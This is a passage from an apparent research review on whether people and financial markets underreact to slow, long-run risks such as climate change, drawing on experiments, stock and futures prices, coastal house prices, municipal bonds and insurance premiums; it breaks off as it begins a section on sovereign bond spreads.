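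These studies judge people against a formula or against the early weeks of an epidemic, when growth was close to exponential. But, as *Intuition and exponential growth* acknowledges, many processes follow such a curve only for a limited time. A forecaster whose 30-year estimate falls below the curve may be allowing for growth to slow. The bias is also irrelevant to harms that grow by the same amount each year, such as a cliff retreating by a metre a year.

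### Small chances that add up

People also find it hard to judge how a constant yearly risk accumulates. In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), Maya Bar-Hillel let participants choose between two bets. They would win the first by drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red. They would win the second by drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag with 10% red marbles, putting the marble back each time. Most people chose the first bet, although its chance of winning was 50% and the second's was 1 − 0.9^7, or 52%. The chances are too close to show how large the misjudgment was, but an error in this direction would make a long-running risk seem too small.

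In a study of contraceptives, Shaklee and Fischhoff (1990) found that people underestimated how much the chance of an unplanned pregnancy rises over years of use. The averaging shortcut that Tetlock and colleagues describe also leads to underestimates.

How people respond to a yearly risk also depends on whether they read the probability or learn it from experience. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron, Weber and colleagues (2004) offered 100 students choices such as a certain loss of 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 32. Half of the students read the probabilities. The others learned about the options by pressing buttons that produced sample outcomes, as often as they liked. The certain loss was preferred by 64% of those who read the probabilities but only 28% of those who sampled, so far more of the samplers accepted the risk of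 the rare, larger loss.

One reason is that the students typically sampled each option only about seven times. With seven samples, there is a 48% chance of missing an outcome that has a 10% probability. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) later concluded from a meta-analysis of more than 70,000 choices that small samples were the main cause of the gap between description and experience, but a gap remained even when there was almost no sampling error.

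The same thing can happen on a floodplain. With the 1% yearly chance in the USGS example, about 74% of residents will see no flood in 30 years, and those who rely on their own experience will underestimate the risk. The other 26% will probably overestimate it. Small samples therefore don't necessarily lower the average estimate, but they do make the typical resident too optimistic, and that matters if the optimists are the ones who buy the houses.

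### Forgetting what used to be normal

The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly introduced the term "shifting baseline syndrome" in 1995 to describe how each generation of researchers treats the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal. Later losses then look small because nobody compares them with the original stock. Even someone who remembers the last few years accurately can miss how large the cumulative change is.

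*Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change* (Moore, Obradovich, Lehner and colleagues, 2019) estimated how quickly people come to see unusual temperatures as normal. The study compared more than two billion Twitter posts with local temperatures across the continental United States. People posted more about the weather when temperatures were unusual for the place and time of year, but less so if similar temperatures had occurred in recent years. The results imply that people judged what was normal by the weather of roughly two to eight years earlier. Posts in places with repeated extremes did not become less negative, which suggests that people stopped remarking on the temperatures but were no more comfortable with them.

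With such short memories, people would rarely find even rapid warming remarkable. However, the study measured what people chose to talk about, so it is strong evidence about public attention but much weaker evidence about the probabilities people would state.

### From students to professionals and from minutes to decades

Most of these experiments used students or online workers, small payments and tasks that ended the same day. A climate scientist or bond analyst has more training, better data and time to use a computer. Training helps with some errors. In the 2021 version of *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, participants who did better on a short test of careful reasoning reacted more accurately to both weak and strong signals. But the protocol for a systematic review, *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, cites evidence of the bias among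 people with advanced education in mathematics.

Practice is less likely to help with slow risks. Massey and Wu gave people 20 rounds with the same process and told them afterwards whether it had changed. System neglect decreased, but mostly when the signals were precise. Someone forecasting the decline of institutions over 30 years gets noisy signals and perhaps one completed round in a career. They must also estimate the chance of change and the reliability of the evidence, which Massey and Wu gave their participants.

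Results from one type of question may not carry over to another. Fan, Liang and Peng (2021), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, found that people underreacted to signals when inferring a hidden state but overreacted to the same signals when revising a forecast. This may explain why, as Ba and colleagues noted, laboratory studies mostly show underreaction while surveys of households and finance professionals often show overreaction. An experiment in which people are slow to infer that a process has changed may therefore be a poor guide to how they would revise a forecast for 2050.

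People outside the laboratory also have a stake in whether conditions have changed, whereas a student in the experiment has no reason to prefer red balls or blue ones. Massey and Wu suggest that a traditional retailer may be reluctant to recognise the rise of online shopping, particularly after investing heavily in the old business, while investors in technology companies look eagerly for signs of change.

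## Stock and futures prices tested against slow trends

The experiments don't show whether professionals make the same mistakes when their own or their clients' money is at stake. Market prices can be used to test this, because some slow trends are easy to forecast and matter a great deal to particular companies. Researchers who studied share prices mostly found that investors had reacted late, but weather futures prices kept up with the warming climate.

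### How a return-predictability test works

If investors have already acted on public information, it should not predict later returns. When it does, the timing can show how far ahead investors look. *Demographics and Industry Returns*, by DellaVigna and Pollet, illustrates this with school buses. Suppose a baby boom in 2004 means that school bus makers can expect higher profits from 2010. If investors look only five years ahead, share prices don't react in 2004, and returns are unusually high in 2005, when investors first consider 2010 profits. If investors instead overreact in 2004, later returns are unusually low.

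Researchers first measure a slow trend using only the data investors had at the time. They then check that it predicts profits, since otherwise investors would be right to ignore it. Finally, they check whether it predicts *abnormal returns*, which are returns above or below what the shares' exposure to known risks would explain. A common method is to buy the shares the trend favours and sell short the ones it harms, so that movements of the whole market roughly cancel out. If this portfolio reliably makes money, prices did not fully reflect the trend. Researchers usually judge reliability by the t-statistic, which is the average return divided by its standard error, and by convention treat values above about 2 as unlikely to come from chance alone.

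This test is hard to apply to slow trends because even thirty years of monthly returns may include only one or two changes in a trend's direction, or none.

### Births and the five-year horizon

DellaVigna and Pollet studied 48 American industries between 1939 and 2003. They forecast the size of each age group from the current population, birth rates and death rates, and used household surveys going back to 1935 to estimate what people of each age buy. Children need toys and bicycles, for example, and old people need nursing homes. They combined the two to forecast demand for each industry's products. The main results cover the 20 industries most sensitive to the population's age structure, from 1974 to 2003.

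The forecasts predicted profits, as they should. They also predicted share returns. An extra percentage point of yearly demand growth five to ten years ahead, a large difference at nearly two standard deviations, was associated with abnormal returns 5 to 10 percentage points higher in the coming year. Demand growth over the next five years did not reliably predict returns. A portfolio that bought the industries with the best long-range prospects and shorted those with the worst beat standard benchmarks by about 6% a year.

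To work out how far ahead investors look, DellaVigna and Pollet repeated the analysis for demand one year ahead, two years ahead and so on. If investors look h years ahead, prices already reflect demand due sooner than that, and investors haven't yet noticed demand due much later. Only demand about h years away will move prices in the coming year. The forecasts predicted returns when the demand was four to eight years away, most strongly at seven. After allowing for the month in which they measured the population, DellaVigna and Pollet estimated the horizon at 3.5 to 7.5 years. This is close to the limit of what analysts publish. In 1990, 96% of the companies in a large database had a profit forecast for two years ahead, 47% had one for three years and fewer than 10% had one for five years, the longest period in the database.

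Investors accounted for demographic changes due in the next few years but missed those five to ten years ahead. Since both were gradual, this suggests that investors missed the later changes because they were distant. Client impatience doesn't easily explain the result either, because the portfolio paid off within a year. Some unmeasured risk could explain it, but that risk would have to affect industries with good prospects five to ten years ahead and not those with good prospects sooner.

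Returns responded about three times as strongly as profits did, but they should have responded less than one for one if investors had simply ignored the distant future. DellaVigna and Pollet can match the larger response by assuming that investors also extrapolate, expecting some of the higher growth to last once it is near enough for them to notice. In that case, investors would first miss the change and then overreact to it.

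The evidence is also weaker than the 6% suggests. Over the full period from 1939, the portfolio earned about 4% a year, which was not statistically significant, though many of the industries that depend on children were missing from the early data. More of the profit came from the shares the portfolio bought than from those it shorted. We would expect the opposite if the cost of short selling were the main obstacle to correcting the prices. Investors seem to have neglected distant good news at least as much as distant bad news.

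### Drought and food companies

The working paper *Climate Risks and Market Efficiency* (Hong, Li and Xu, 2016) is the source of the best-known figure on climate risk and share prices. A portfolio that bought food companies in countries without drought and shorted those in countries with drought returned 9.2% a year between 1985 and 2015. The paper measured drought with the Palmer index, which combines temperature and soil moisture, and averaged it over the previous 36 months. The 9.2% therefore shows how shares responded to recent dry years rather than to a slow trend.

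In the published version (Hong, Li and Xu, 2019), the main measure is the long-run trend. For each country, Hong and colleagues fitted the equation

D(t) = a + b × t + c × D(t − 1) + error

where D(t) is the Palmer index in month t. The term with c accounts for the fact that a dry month usually follows another dry month, and b is the trend. They used data from about 1900 up to the month in question, ranked 31 countries by b and divided them into fifths. Peru and Israel had some of the worst trends, and New Zealand and Australia were becoming wetter.

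Over the following three years, food companies' profits fell by 0.46% of assets in the fifth with the worst trends and rose by 0.61% in the fifth with the best. Shares in the worst group earned 0.33% a month more than safe US government debt, compared with 0.89% in the best group. The difference of 0.56% a month is about 7% a year, with a t-statistic of 2.03, down from 2.74 in the working paper. After adjusting for currency risk, the difference shrinks to 0.44% a month, with a t-statistic of 1.56. It is larger and statistically significant when the portfolio holds its shares for two or three years.

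Baolian Wang, in conference slides also titled *Climate Risks and Market Efficiency*, objected that the portfolio compares about six countries with six others and that the drought measure is highly persistent. The two problems make each other worse. Hong and colleagues got similar results when they ranked the countries only once, in 1984, and took this as a sign that they had captured a long-run trend. But it also means that the portfolio held much the same countries for thirty years, so any other difference between food companies in Peru and Israel and those in New Zealand and Australia would have "predicted" returns equally well. A few more months of data wouldn't solve this, and Wang asked, half seriously, whether it would take another thirty years.

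The best reply is a placebo test in which Hong and colleagues built the same portfolio for other industries and found no significant effect in any of them. The estimate for utilities, which also need a lot of water, was larger than the one for food but too imprecise to be statistically significant. The test makes it unlikely that the countries with worsening drought simply had worse stock markets overall. However, it can't rule out differences specific to food, such as farm subsidies, which Wang also mentioned.

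Wang also doubted the size of the effect. A gap in profits of about 1% of assets every three years would add up to 10% over thirty years, and it is hard to believe that investors would overlook something so large. Hong and colleagues calculated that the profits of companies in the worst group grew about 21.5% less over three years than those in the best group, and that their shares returned about 23% less. If both numbers are right, prices had reflected almost none of the trend in advance. Hong and colleagues were "modest" about the results because of the small number of countries, and noted that the trade would have been expensive because most of the companies were small or medium-sized.

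### News that arrives in small pieces

In *Frog in the Pan*, Da, Gurun and Warachka (2014) used far more data to test whether investors respond more slowly to a stream of minor news than to one dramatic announcement with the same total effect on a company's value. The title comes from the story of the frog that jumps out of boiling water but stays in water that warms gradually.

They started from *momentum*, the tendency of shares that have done well over the past year to go on doing well for some months, and of those that have done badly to go on doing badly. For each share, they then measured how the past year's return had come about:

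ID = sign of the year's return × (share of days with a fall − share of days with a rise)

Suppose two shares both gained 30%. The first rose on 56% of days and fell on 42%, so its ID is −0.14, which means the gain was gradual. The second rose on 46% of days and fell on 53%, so its ID is +0.07, and a few big jumps must account for the gain.

Between 1927 and 2007, buying past winners and shorting past losers earned 5.94% over six months when the earlier returns had been gradual, and lost 2.07% when they had come in jumps. The t-statistic for the difference was 8.54. The profits after gradual news lasted eight months and did not reverse later, whereas profits caused by investor overreaction would have. Analysts also made larger forecasting errors about companies with gradual news. The effect was weaker where media coverage was greater, but this is only suggestive because journalists choose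 what to cover.

The apparent conflict between these results and the card experiments, in which people overreacted to weak signals, may come from a difference in attention. Participants had to look at the card, whereas Da and colleagues assume that investors don't process news below a certain size until later. That assumption fits the exception that Augenblick and colleagues made for information so weak that people ignore it.

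A more serious worry is that Da and colleagues measured the news by the share price itself. If investors took months to digest one big announcement, the price would drift upwards in small steps, just as it would if the news had arrived gradually. Da and colleagues respond that their measure has almost no correlation with another measure of how slowly a share price absorbs news about the whole market. They also got similar results when they used analysts' monthly forecast revisions instead of daily returns.

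Later research supports the finding. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study that compared several theories of momentum on international data, and only the frog-in-the-pan theory held up in every test. *A frog in every pan* (Xiang, Song and colleagues, 2022) reports the same pattern between companies with economic links. Investors were slow to apply news about one company to the other when it arrived gradually, but quick when it arrived suddenly.

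This study has the strongest statistical evidence of the three on share prices, but it covers the shortest period. It concerns news that builds up over a year and enters prices a few months late, and a trend that takes decades may behave differently. The data in the three studies end in 2003, 2007 and 2014, several years before each study was published. Since publication, anyone has been able to copy the trades, which may have made them less profitable.

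### Weather futures that kept up with the climate

The main evidence on the other side comes from *Market Expectations of a Warming Climate* (Schlenker and Taylor, 2019), a study of Chicago Mercantile Exchange contracts whose value depends on the temperature at airports in eight American cities. Summer contracts pay according to the number of *cooling degree days* in a month. Each day adds the number of degrees by which its average temperature exceeds 65°F, so an 85°F day adds 20 and a day at or below 65°F adds zero. Each degree day is worth $20, so a trader who buys a July contract at 300 gains $600 if the month ends at 330. Winter contracts count degrees below 65°F instead. Most traders are insurers and companies with weather risks of their own, such as energy suppliers that would sell less heating oil in a mild winter.

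Schlenker and Taylor used prices from about four weeks before each month began. Weather forecasts are of little use that far ahead, so the price should reflect what traders think is normal for that month in the current climate. From 2001 to 2020, the price of a summer contract rose by an average of 2.4 degree days a year, or about $1,000 per contract over the whole period. This was close to the trend in climate models. Thermometers at the airports showed an increase of about 3 degree days a year. Winter contracts fell by 1 degree day a year, compared with a measured fall of 2. Temperatures vary so much from year to year that neither gap is statistically significant, but prices may have lagged slightly behind the measured warming.

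The matching trends are weaker evidence of foresight than they appear. Under steady warming, a trader who knew nothing about climate models and always bid the average of the previous ten years would also raise bids by 2.4 degree days a year. Those bids would be too low every year by about 13 degree days, or $260 per contract, but a comparison of trends can't detect that error.

Schlenker and Taylor's better evidence comes from differences between cities and months. If traders had only extrapolated from recent weather, prices should have risen most in the cities and months where measured temperatures had risen most. Instead, prices followed the pattern in the climate models more closely, particularly after 2006. The one exception was in four northern cities, including New York and Chicago, where prices from about 2007 implied that February was getting colder. Schlenker and Taylor attribute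 this to new research on the polar vortex, a mass of cold Arctic air. That would mean traders responded very quickly to the research, but measured temperatures did not show the cooling, so the traders may simply have been wrong.

Trading was thin, and the exchange dropped several other cities for lack of interest. Schlenker and Taylor therefore repeated the analysis without the weeks when a price had not changed. They lost about half the data but found similar trends.

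Pricing these contracts also takes less foresight than pricing a share. A trader in 2015 had to know the climate of 2015, not predict that of 2050, and anyone who got it wrong found out within about two months. As BloombergQuint's *Markets Don't Buy Republican Skepticism on Climate Change* pointed out, investors might recognise warming as it happens and still not believe the more extreme long-term scenarios.

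### Heat, storms and the share prices of large companies

Some newer research suggests that share prices have begun to reflect heat risk. In *Is Physical Climate Risk Priced?*, Acharya, Johnson and colleagues (2022) estimated that S&P 500 companies one standard deviation more exposed to heat stress had expected returns about 0.45 percentage points higher. Higher expected returns mean that investors pay less for the exposed shares to compensate for the risk of holding them. If investors had overlooked the risk, the exposed shares would have done worse than others, as in the drought study.

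However, Acharya and colleagues found this robustly only from 2013–15 onwards, and mostly not for other physical risks. Scientists projected warming long before then, so investors may have been decades late. Alternatively, heat may have begun to matter to large American companies only recently, or the other risks may be too small or too local to affect them much.

*Physical climate risks and equity markets* (Bagnara and Bouchet, 2026), a survey of 47 studies, found that share prices mostly fall after extreme heat, tropical cyclones and droughts. These falls don't show that investors had neglected the risks beforehand. Suppose a company has a 2% chance each year of a hurricane that would destroy a tenth of its value. Investors who know this will pay less for the shares all along, but the price will still drop by about a tenth when the hurricane comes. Bagnara and Bouchet, who work for an investment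 research company, also call chronic risks such as sea-level rise a blind spot in the research. Most of the studies cover sudden events in the United States, so they provide little evidence about slow-onset risks.

### Which trends prices miss

The temperature trend behind the weather futures is as slow as the drought trend, so slowness alone can't explain why prices reflected one and apparently missed the other. Weather contracts are also easier to price, because a fixed formula sets the payout from temperature readings. To price a food company, an investor must work out how drought affects harvests, how harvests affect costs, and how much of the cost customers will bear. Weather traders also specialise in the subject and learn every month how accurate they were.

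We can't tell from this comparison which difference matters most, because they all occur together. Comparisons within each study are more useful. DellaVigna and Pollet looked at the same kind of forecast for the same industries, and only the time horizon varied. Investors handled the link between births and profits well when the profits were less than about four years away, so the calculation's complexity was not the obstacle. On this evidence, the weather futures are not really a counterexample, because they pay out well within the period that stock investors also handle well.

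Inexperience might explain the drought result, but distance in time can't, because the effect on profits appeared within three years. In the 2016 working paper, Hong and colleagues found that the underreaction was more than twice as large in countries that had seen little drought in the past. But this comparison splits an already small group of countries, and the drought study is statistically the weakest of the four.

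Da and colleagues held the size of the news constant and varied how it arrived. Their result suggests a different, milder failure, in which investors miss small changes but catch up within months. The demographic evidence suggests that the delay is much longer for a harm more than about five years away, and that prices hardly respond until the harm is close enough to appear in analysts' forecasts.

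## House and municipal bond prices in places exposed to rising seas and floods

Share prices seem to respond late to changes more than about five years away. Home buyers have more reason to look ahead, because many borrow for thirty years and a house can stand for a century. *Does Climate Change Affect Real Estate Prices?* (Baldauf, Garlappi and Yannelis, 2020) cites an estimate that the sea could cover about 2% of American homes, together worth $882 billion, by 2100. Economists disagree about whether buyers already pay less for such homes, and even if they do, the discount could be too small.

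### Comparing similar houses

A simple comparison of the prices of exposed and unexposed houses would be misleading, because people like to live by the sea. Six feet of sea-level rise would flood about 30% of homes within a quarter of a mile of the American coast, but only 5% of those between a quarter of a mile and a mile away. Exposed houses therefore tend to be closer to the beach, and might sell for more than other houses even if buyers subtracted the full cost of future flooding. Elevation also distorts the comparison, because a higher house may have a better view and be safer in the next storm, so its higher price needn't reflect concern about sea levels in 2080.

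Bernstein, Gustafson and Lewis (2017), in *Disaster on the Horizon*, compared only closely matched houses. Matched houses were of the same type, had the same number of bedrooms, sold in the same month and zip code, and were in the same 200-foot band of distance from the coast and the same 2-metre band of elevation. Houses within the same elevation band can still differ by more than a century in when they are expected to flood. Among 460,000 sales from 2007 to 2016, houses that six feet of sea-level rise would flood sold for 6.6% less than their matches. The discount was 14.7% for houses that would flood after one foot of rise, and 4.4% for those that would flood only after six.

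Rents did not differ between exposed and unexposed houses, which suggests that the exposed houses were not worse places to live. This check doesn't cover costs that landlords pay, such as insurance and storm repairs. But Bernstein and colleagues got similar results when they left out areas with recent floods, which makes storm damage a less likely explanation for the lower prices.

Murfin and Spiegel (2020), in *Is the Risk of Sea Level Rise Capitalized in Residential Real Estate?*, compared places where the land is rising or sinking at different rates, and found almost no effect on prices. The sea is rising by about an eighth of an inch a year, and at that rate would take 288 years to reach a house three feet above the tide. If the land is also sinking by an eighth of an inch a year, it would take only 144. Buyers who care about rising seas should therefore pay more for extra elevation in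 places like Galveston, Texas, where the land is sinking, than in places like Juneau, Alaska, where it is rising faster than the sea. In sales from 23 coastal states between the late 1960s and 2017, buyers paid about the same for extra elevation in both kinds of place.

The results may conflict because buyers don't know about land movement. The public maps that Bernstein and colleagues used leave it out because the government agency that makes them considers it too uncertain. If buyers relied on such maps, both results could be right, but buyers in Galveston would be missing a real part of their risk. Baldauf and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that land tends to sink in places such as Texas and Louisiana, where more people doubt climate change.

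Phan and Weitzel (2025), in *Sea Level Rise and Effects on House Prices*, matched home sales with newer maps that show sea level rise in half-foot steps, and again found that exposed homes sell for less. They did not publish the size of the discount, so their result supports only the direction of the effect that Bernstein and colleagues found.

Even a price discount near zero could be correct. Spiegel argues in a Yale article, which Low (2021) reposted as *The Reason Rising Seas Aren't Causing Coastal Property Value Declines*, that most waterfront houses will wear out before the sea reaches them. Owners can rebuild on stilts, and cities may build barriers at someone else's expense. The rate at which buyers discount future losses matters even more. Bernstein and colleagues calculated that the price discounts they found would be right if the sea rose one foot within 78 years and six feet within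 122, and if flooded houses became worthless. These dates are statistically compatible with government projections, but the calculation implies a discount rate of about 2.5% a year. At 5%, a total loss in 122 years should lower the price by only 0.3%, so buyers who took off 4.4% would be overreacting.

### Buyers who disagree

The discount varied widely by type of buyer. Bernstein and colleagues found a discount of about 10% when the buyer was an investor or wanted a second home, and almost none when the buyer planned to live in the house. The discount for investors was as large in places where few residents worried about climate change as in places where many did. For people buying a home to live in, it depended heavily on local worry, and was 8.5% in counties at the 90th percentile of worry.

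Baldauf and colleagues found a similar pattern in repeated sales of more than ten million homes. Where the share of residents who believed in climate change was one standard deviation above the national average, homes projected to be underwater sold for about 7% less. In the study's model, doubters don't close the gap by buying these cheaper homes because people prefer to live among neighbours who share their beliefs. The gap shows that some buyers are wrong, but not whether believers pay too little or doubters pay too much. Yannelis, Garlappi and Baldauf later noted that the two groups might agree about how much the sea will rise but disagree about whether anyone will build a sea wall.

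To find out who is wrong, researchers need to compare people's beliefs about flood risk with a flood model. Bakkensen and Barrage did this in *Going Underwater?*, using a door-to-door survey in Rhode Island. People on the coast worried less about flooding than their inland neighbours did, as NBER's *Shore Dwellers Perceive Less Risk from Flooding* reports. We would expect this if optimists outbid everyone else for coastal homes, as in Miller's theory of disagreement. But respondents also significantly underestimated flood risk, which disagreement alone would not produce. Bakkensen and Barrage estimated that coastal prices in their main study area were 6% to 13% too high.

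Bernstein and colleagues found that the investors' discount nearly disappeared where homes were selling unusually easily, which also supports Miller's theory. When a home attracts many bidders, the winner is more likely to be someone who isn't worried about the sea. Most American homes attract only one bid, which may be why the discount survives elsewhere.

### How overvalued are homes at risk of flooding?

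A 2023 estimate put the nationwide overvaluation of homes at risk of flooding at $187 billion. It covers floods from rivers, heavy rain and the sea, but includes only damage between 2020 and 2050. Most of it therefore concerns an existing danger that climate change is making worse, not land that will be under the sea in 2100.

The researchers first estimated how much buyers should take off a home's price for flood risk. They used a flood model to estimate the depth of water at each home in floods of different rarity, and standard formulas to convert depth into damage. They then multiplied the damage from each flood by its probability and discounted the total at 3% a year.

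They then used changes in official flood maps to estimate how much buyers actually discount homes for flood risk. When the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) redraws a map, some homes enter the zone with a yearly flood risk of at least 1%. The researchers compared sales of the same homes before and after such changes and found that entering the zone lowered the price by an average of 2.8%. Earlier research had found no discount just outside the zone, so they assumed there was none there.

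A house that would be worth $300,000 without flood risk might have expected flood damage of $1,500 a year. Over 30 years, at a 3% discount rate, that damage has a present value of about $29,400. If the house is in the official flood zone, buyers take off 2.8%, or $8,400, so the price is about $21,000 too high. If it is outside the zone, the full $29,400 counts as overvaluation.

The estimated national total falls from $237 billion at a 1% discount rate to $121 billion at 7%. The choice of damage benchmark matters about as much. An earlier national estimate was less than half as large, mainly because it measured risk by federal flood insurance premiums, which were often subsidised. The flood model is also uncertain, since national models differ on which places are most exposed. The property data lacked ground-floor heights, which largely determine the damage, so the estimate relied on general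 assumptions about them.

Homes outside the official zone account for 69% of the overvaluation, but the assumption about them matters less than that share suggests. Giving them a discount too lowers the total by only 2% to 22%. The overvaluation is also concentrated, with about 11% of the homes accounting for 80% of it and more than half overvalued by less than 1%. The typical buyer of a flood-prone house therefore overpays by little, if at all.

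It may not be a mistake, because the estimate counts all expected damage to the building, including damage that insurers or taxpayers will pay for. But some evidence suggests that buyers lack information. Entering the flood zone lowered prices by 9.7% in counties where sellers had to disclose flood risk and residents were relatively worried about climate change. Where sellers did not have to disclose it, the discount was about 2.5%, regardless of how worried residents were. States with disclosure laws may differ in other ways, so experiments that show buyers flood scores are a better test of whether information changes their behavior.

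### School bonds and the science of sea level

Most home buyers are amateurs who buy a house only a few times, while the municipal bond market has more professional investors, who can spread their money over many places. *Sea Level Rise Exposure and Municipal Bond Yields* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Gustafson and colleagues, 2022) studied bonds issued by American school districts, which repay them largely from local property taxes. If the sea ruins many of a district's houses, the district may struggle to repay its bonds.

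They compared districts in the same county and month, so that a local recession or hurricane season would affect all the districts being compared. The main sample had 31,352 bonds from 373 districts, but none from Florida, where whole counties issue the bonds. They measured exposure as the share of a district's homes that six feet of sea-level rise would flood.

Exposed districts began to pay more around 2011, and the difference was statistically significant by 2013. In 2015, a district with ten percentage points more of its homes exposed paid an extra 0.053 percentage points of interest a year, or $5,300 on $10 million of debt. That is 9% of the average gap in interest rates between these bonds and the safest municipal bonds. The effect was larger for bonds with longer to run, as one would expect if investors worry about a slow-onset risk. Exposure to storm surges did not explain the effect.

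Investors may have started charging for the risk in 2013 because scientists had recently become more worried. From 2007 to 2010, the average worst-case projection of sea-level rise by 2100 went from about 3 feet to 5. The average projection changed little after 2009, but the range of projections kept widening. The extra interest followed this range more closely than it followed the median projection, which makes sense because a bondholder gains nothing if the sea rises less than expected but may lose money if it rises much more. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found the same effect after accounting for house prices.

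These results make it hard to say that investors neglected the risk before 2013, although they took a few years to respond to the new worst case. Public interest in sea-level rise grew at the same time, and Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't rule out that this attention, as well as the science, moved prices. An earlier study by Painter dated the effect to 2007. When Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues repeated Painter's analysis, the effect was largest in 2009 and then faded, which suggests that the financial crisis caused it.

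House prices changed at about the same time, but only for some buyers. After 2014, the discount that Bernstein and colleagues measured rose from 8.7% to 14.8% among investors and second-home buyers, but not among people buying a home to live in. The better-informed buyers seem to have responded within a few years to news about a harm at least half a century away. Stock investors in the demographic study did not appear to look nearly that far ahead.

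### Fewer sales first, lower prices later

House prices can also stay high for years because owners refuse to sell for less. In coastal Florida, Keys and Mulder (2022), in *Neglected No More*, found that the number of homes sold in the most exposed communities fell by 20% relative to less exposed ones from 2013 to 2016, while prices in both rose together. Sellers kept asking for high prices, and unsold homes accumulated. Prices in the exposed communities fell later, and by 2019 they were down 5% relative to the less exposed ones. A researcher who looked only at prices in 2016 would have missed that many buyers were already staying away.

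Some price adjustment looks gradual. *Sea Level Rise and Home Prices* found that exposed homes on Long Island appreciated 0.8 percentage points less per year between 2000 and 2017, or about 13% in total. However, Hurricane Sandy hit the island in 2012, and a 17-year average can make one sharp fall look like a steady decline.

Hurricane Sandy lowered the prices of lightly flooded homes in New York City by 5% to 7% and of those with average flooding by 8% to 13%, according to slides from Columbia Business School. Homes that had not flooded but that FEMA's new maps put in the flood zone lost as much as 18%. Since the storm had not damaged these homes, buyers had either learned something new from the maps or expected higher insurance bills, which could rise by as much as $2,500 a year. Paying that amount forever would have a present value of $50,000 at a 5% discount rate.

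Freddie Mac (2022) found that after Hurricane Irma in 2017, Florida homes exposed to sea-level rise sold at significant discounts, even outside the official flood zone. But the study had no data on storm damage, only on each house's condition at the time of sale.

### Insurance bills as a late signal

Home insurance premiums may give buyers little warning before a disaster, because contracts usually last only one year and insurers tend to raise prices after they have lost money. Research cited in Resources for the Future's *The Evolving US Homeowners Insurance Market* (2026) found that after a year of large losses, premiums rose 6.2% on average and the share of policies that insurers declined to renew roughly doubled. At least a dozen insurers left Louisiana after four major hurricanes in 2020 and 2021, according to the Levy Economics Institute's *A Premium Crisis*.

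Regulation delays the signal further. In 27 states, insurers need approval before they can raise rates, and they sometimes offset low rates in strict states by charging more elsewhere. Owners who lose their policy can often turn to a state-created insurer of last resort. California's had 684,388 policies in March 2026, covering $750 billion of property. When these insurers lose money, they usually charge all the state's policyholders, so people in safe places help cover losses on homes in dangerous ones.

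House prices respond strongly when premiums rise. In *Property Insurance and Disaster Risk* (2024, revised November 2025), Keys and Mulder worked out premiums from 74 million mortgage payments. The average premium rose from $1,690 in 2017 to $2,750 in 2024, an increase of 28% after inflation. GAO's *Homeowners Insurance* (2026) found that premiums rose only 3% nationally after inflation between 2019 and 2024, but 25% or more in parts of the southern coast. The national figures cover different years and use different data, but both studies found the largest increases where disasters are most likely.

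Part of the increase came from reinsurance, which insurers buy to cover very large losses. Its price roughly doubled between 2018 and 2024. Reinsurance matters most in places where a single hurricane or wildfire could destroy many houses at once, so Keys and Mulder compared places with similar expected losses but different exposure to such catastrophes. In the most exposed tenth of zip codes, higher reinsurance prices added $425 to the yearly premium and lowered the average home value in 2024 by nearly $44,000. Brown and Rojanasakul (2025) reported in the *New York Times* a fall of about $20,500 for the most exposed quarter.

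The fall in value is about a hundred times the yearly increase in premiums. It would be justified if buyers expected to pay the extra $425 a year forever and discounted future payments at only 1% a year. At 5%, the extra payments would be worth $8,500 today. Buyers may instead expect premiums to keep rising, or treat the bill as evidence that their home is in more danger than they had thought. The second explanation would fit the study's finding that prices fell more where climate models predict growing risk, with homes in the most exposed tenth of zip codes losing 11% relative to others.

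These results concern hurricanes and wildfires, because ordinary home insurance excludes floods. Most flood insurance comes from a federal programme that recently began to charge each home according to its own risk. The law limits increases for existing customers to 18% a year, so a premium takes seven years to triple. Many owners have dropped their cover rather than pay more, and they no longer get a yearly bill that reflects the danger. The Environmental Defense Fund (2025) found that the new prices reduced sales of new policies by 11% to 39% and renewals by 5% to 13%, with the largest reductions in poorer areas.

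### Neglect, disagreement or subsidy

The evidence for disagreement is the most direct. Exposed homes sell at different discounts depending on what local people believe about the risk, and on whether the buyer is an investor or plans to move in. These gaps would be hard to explain if all buyers expected the same government rescue or had all overlooked the risk from the sea. But disagreement alone doesn't make prices too high on average, and there is no agreed correct price to compare them with when the harms fall in the next century.

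The evidence that buyers neglect risk is stronger for floods that could happen this year than for rising seas. The Rhode Island survey measured people's beliefs and found that their estimates were too low. Some New York homes lost value without flooding, and discounts were larger in states with disclosure laws, which also suggests that buyers had missed available information. Most of this evidence concerns a danger whose timing is hard to predict but that does not develop slowly. In the studies of rising seas, the clearest sign of neglect is that buyers ignore land movement, though Spiegel thinks they may be right not to worry.

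Subsidies also keep prices up. The fall in house prices after reinsurance became more expensive fits this explanation, because it occurred even when Keys and Mulder compared places with similar expected losses. But higher premiums may also have alerted people to the danger, so we can't tell from the size of the fall how much of the old price depended on cheap insurance. The simulation in *Policy and market forces delay real estate price declines on the US coast* is meant to isolate the effect of government support. According to Duke University, coastal prices in the model eventually fall without federal money for managing the coast and tax breaks for wealthy owners. The model shows how subsidies could delay a fall, but not how much of today's prices they explain.

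These causes also reinforce each other. An owner with cheap insurance has little reason to study flood maps, and optimists can outbid worried buyers more easily when neither group expects to pay for the damage. Prices may then fall suddenly when owners lose that protection. Keys told Knowledge at Wharton that much of a home's value today depends on its future value, so prices needn't fall steadily as the water rises.

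## Sovereign bonds, credit ratings and the decay of political institutions

Home buyers can check a map for the risk from rising seas, but nothing similar shows when a country's courts will stop constraining its government. If the courts do stop, the whole population shares the harm. The closest thing to a market price for this kind of decay is the interest rate a government pays to borrow. Investors charge more where politics is riskier, but they mainly care about being repaid, and a country can lose much of its democracy and still pay its debts.

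### How political decay could affect borrowing costs

A *yield spread* is the extra interest that a government's bonds pay compared with those of a safer borrower, such as Germany. If investors only wanted to cover their expected losses, the spread would be roughly

s = h × L

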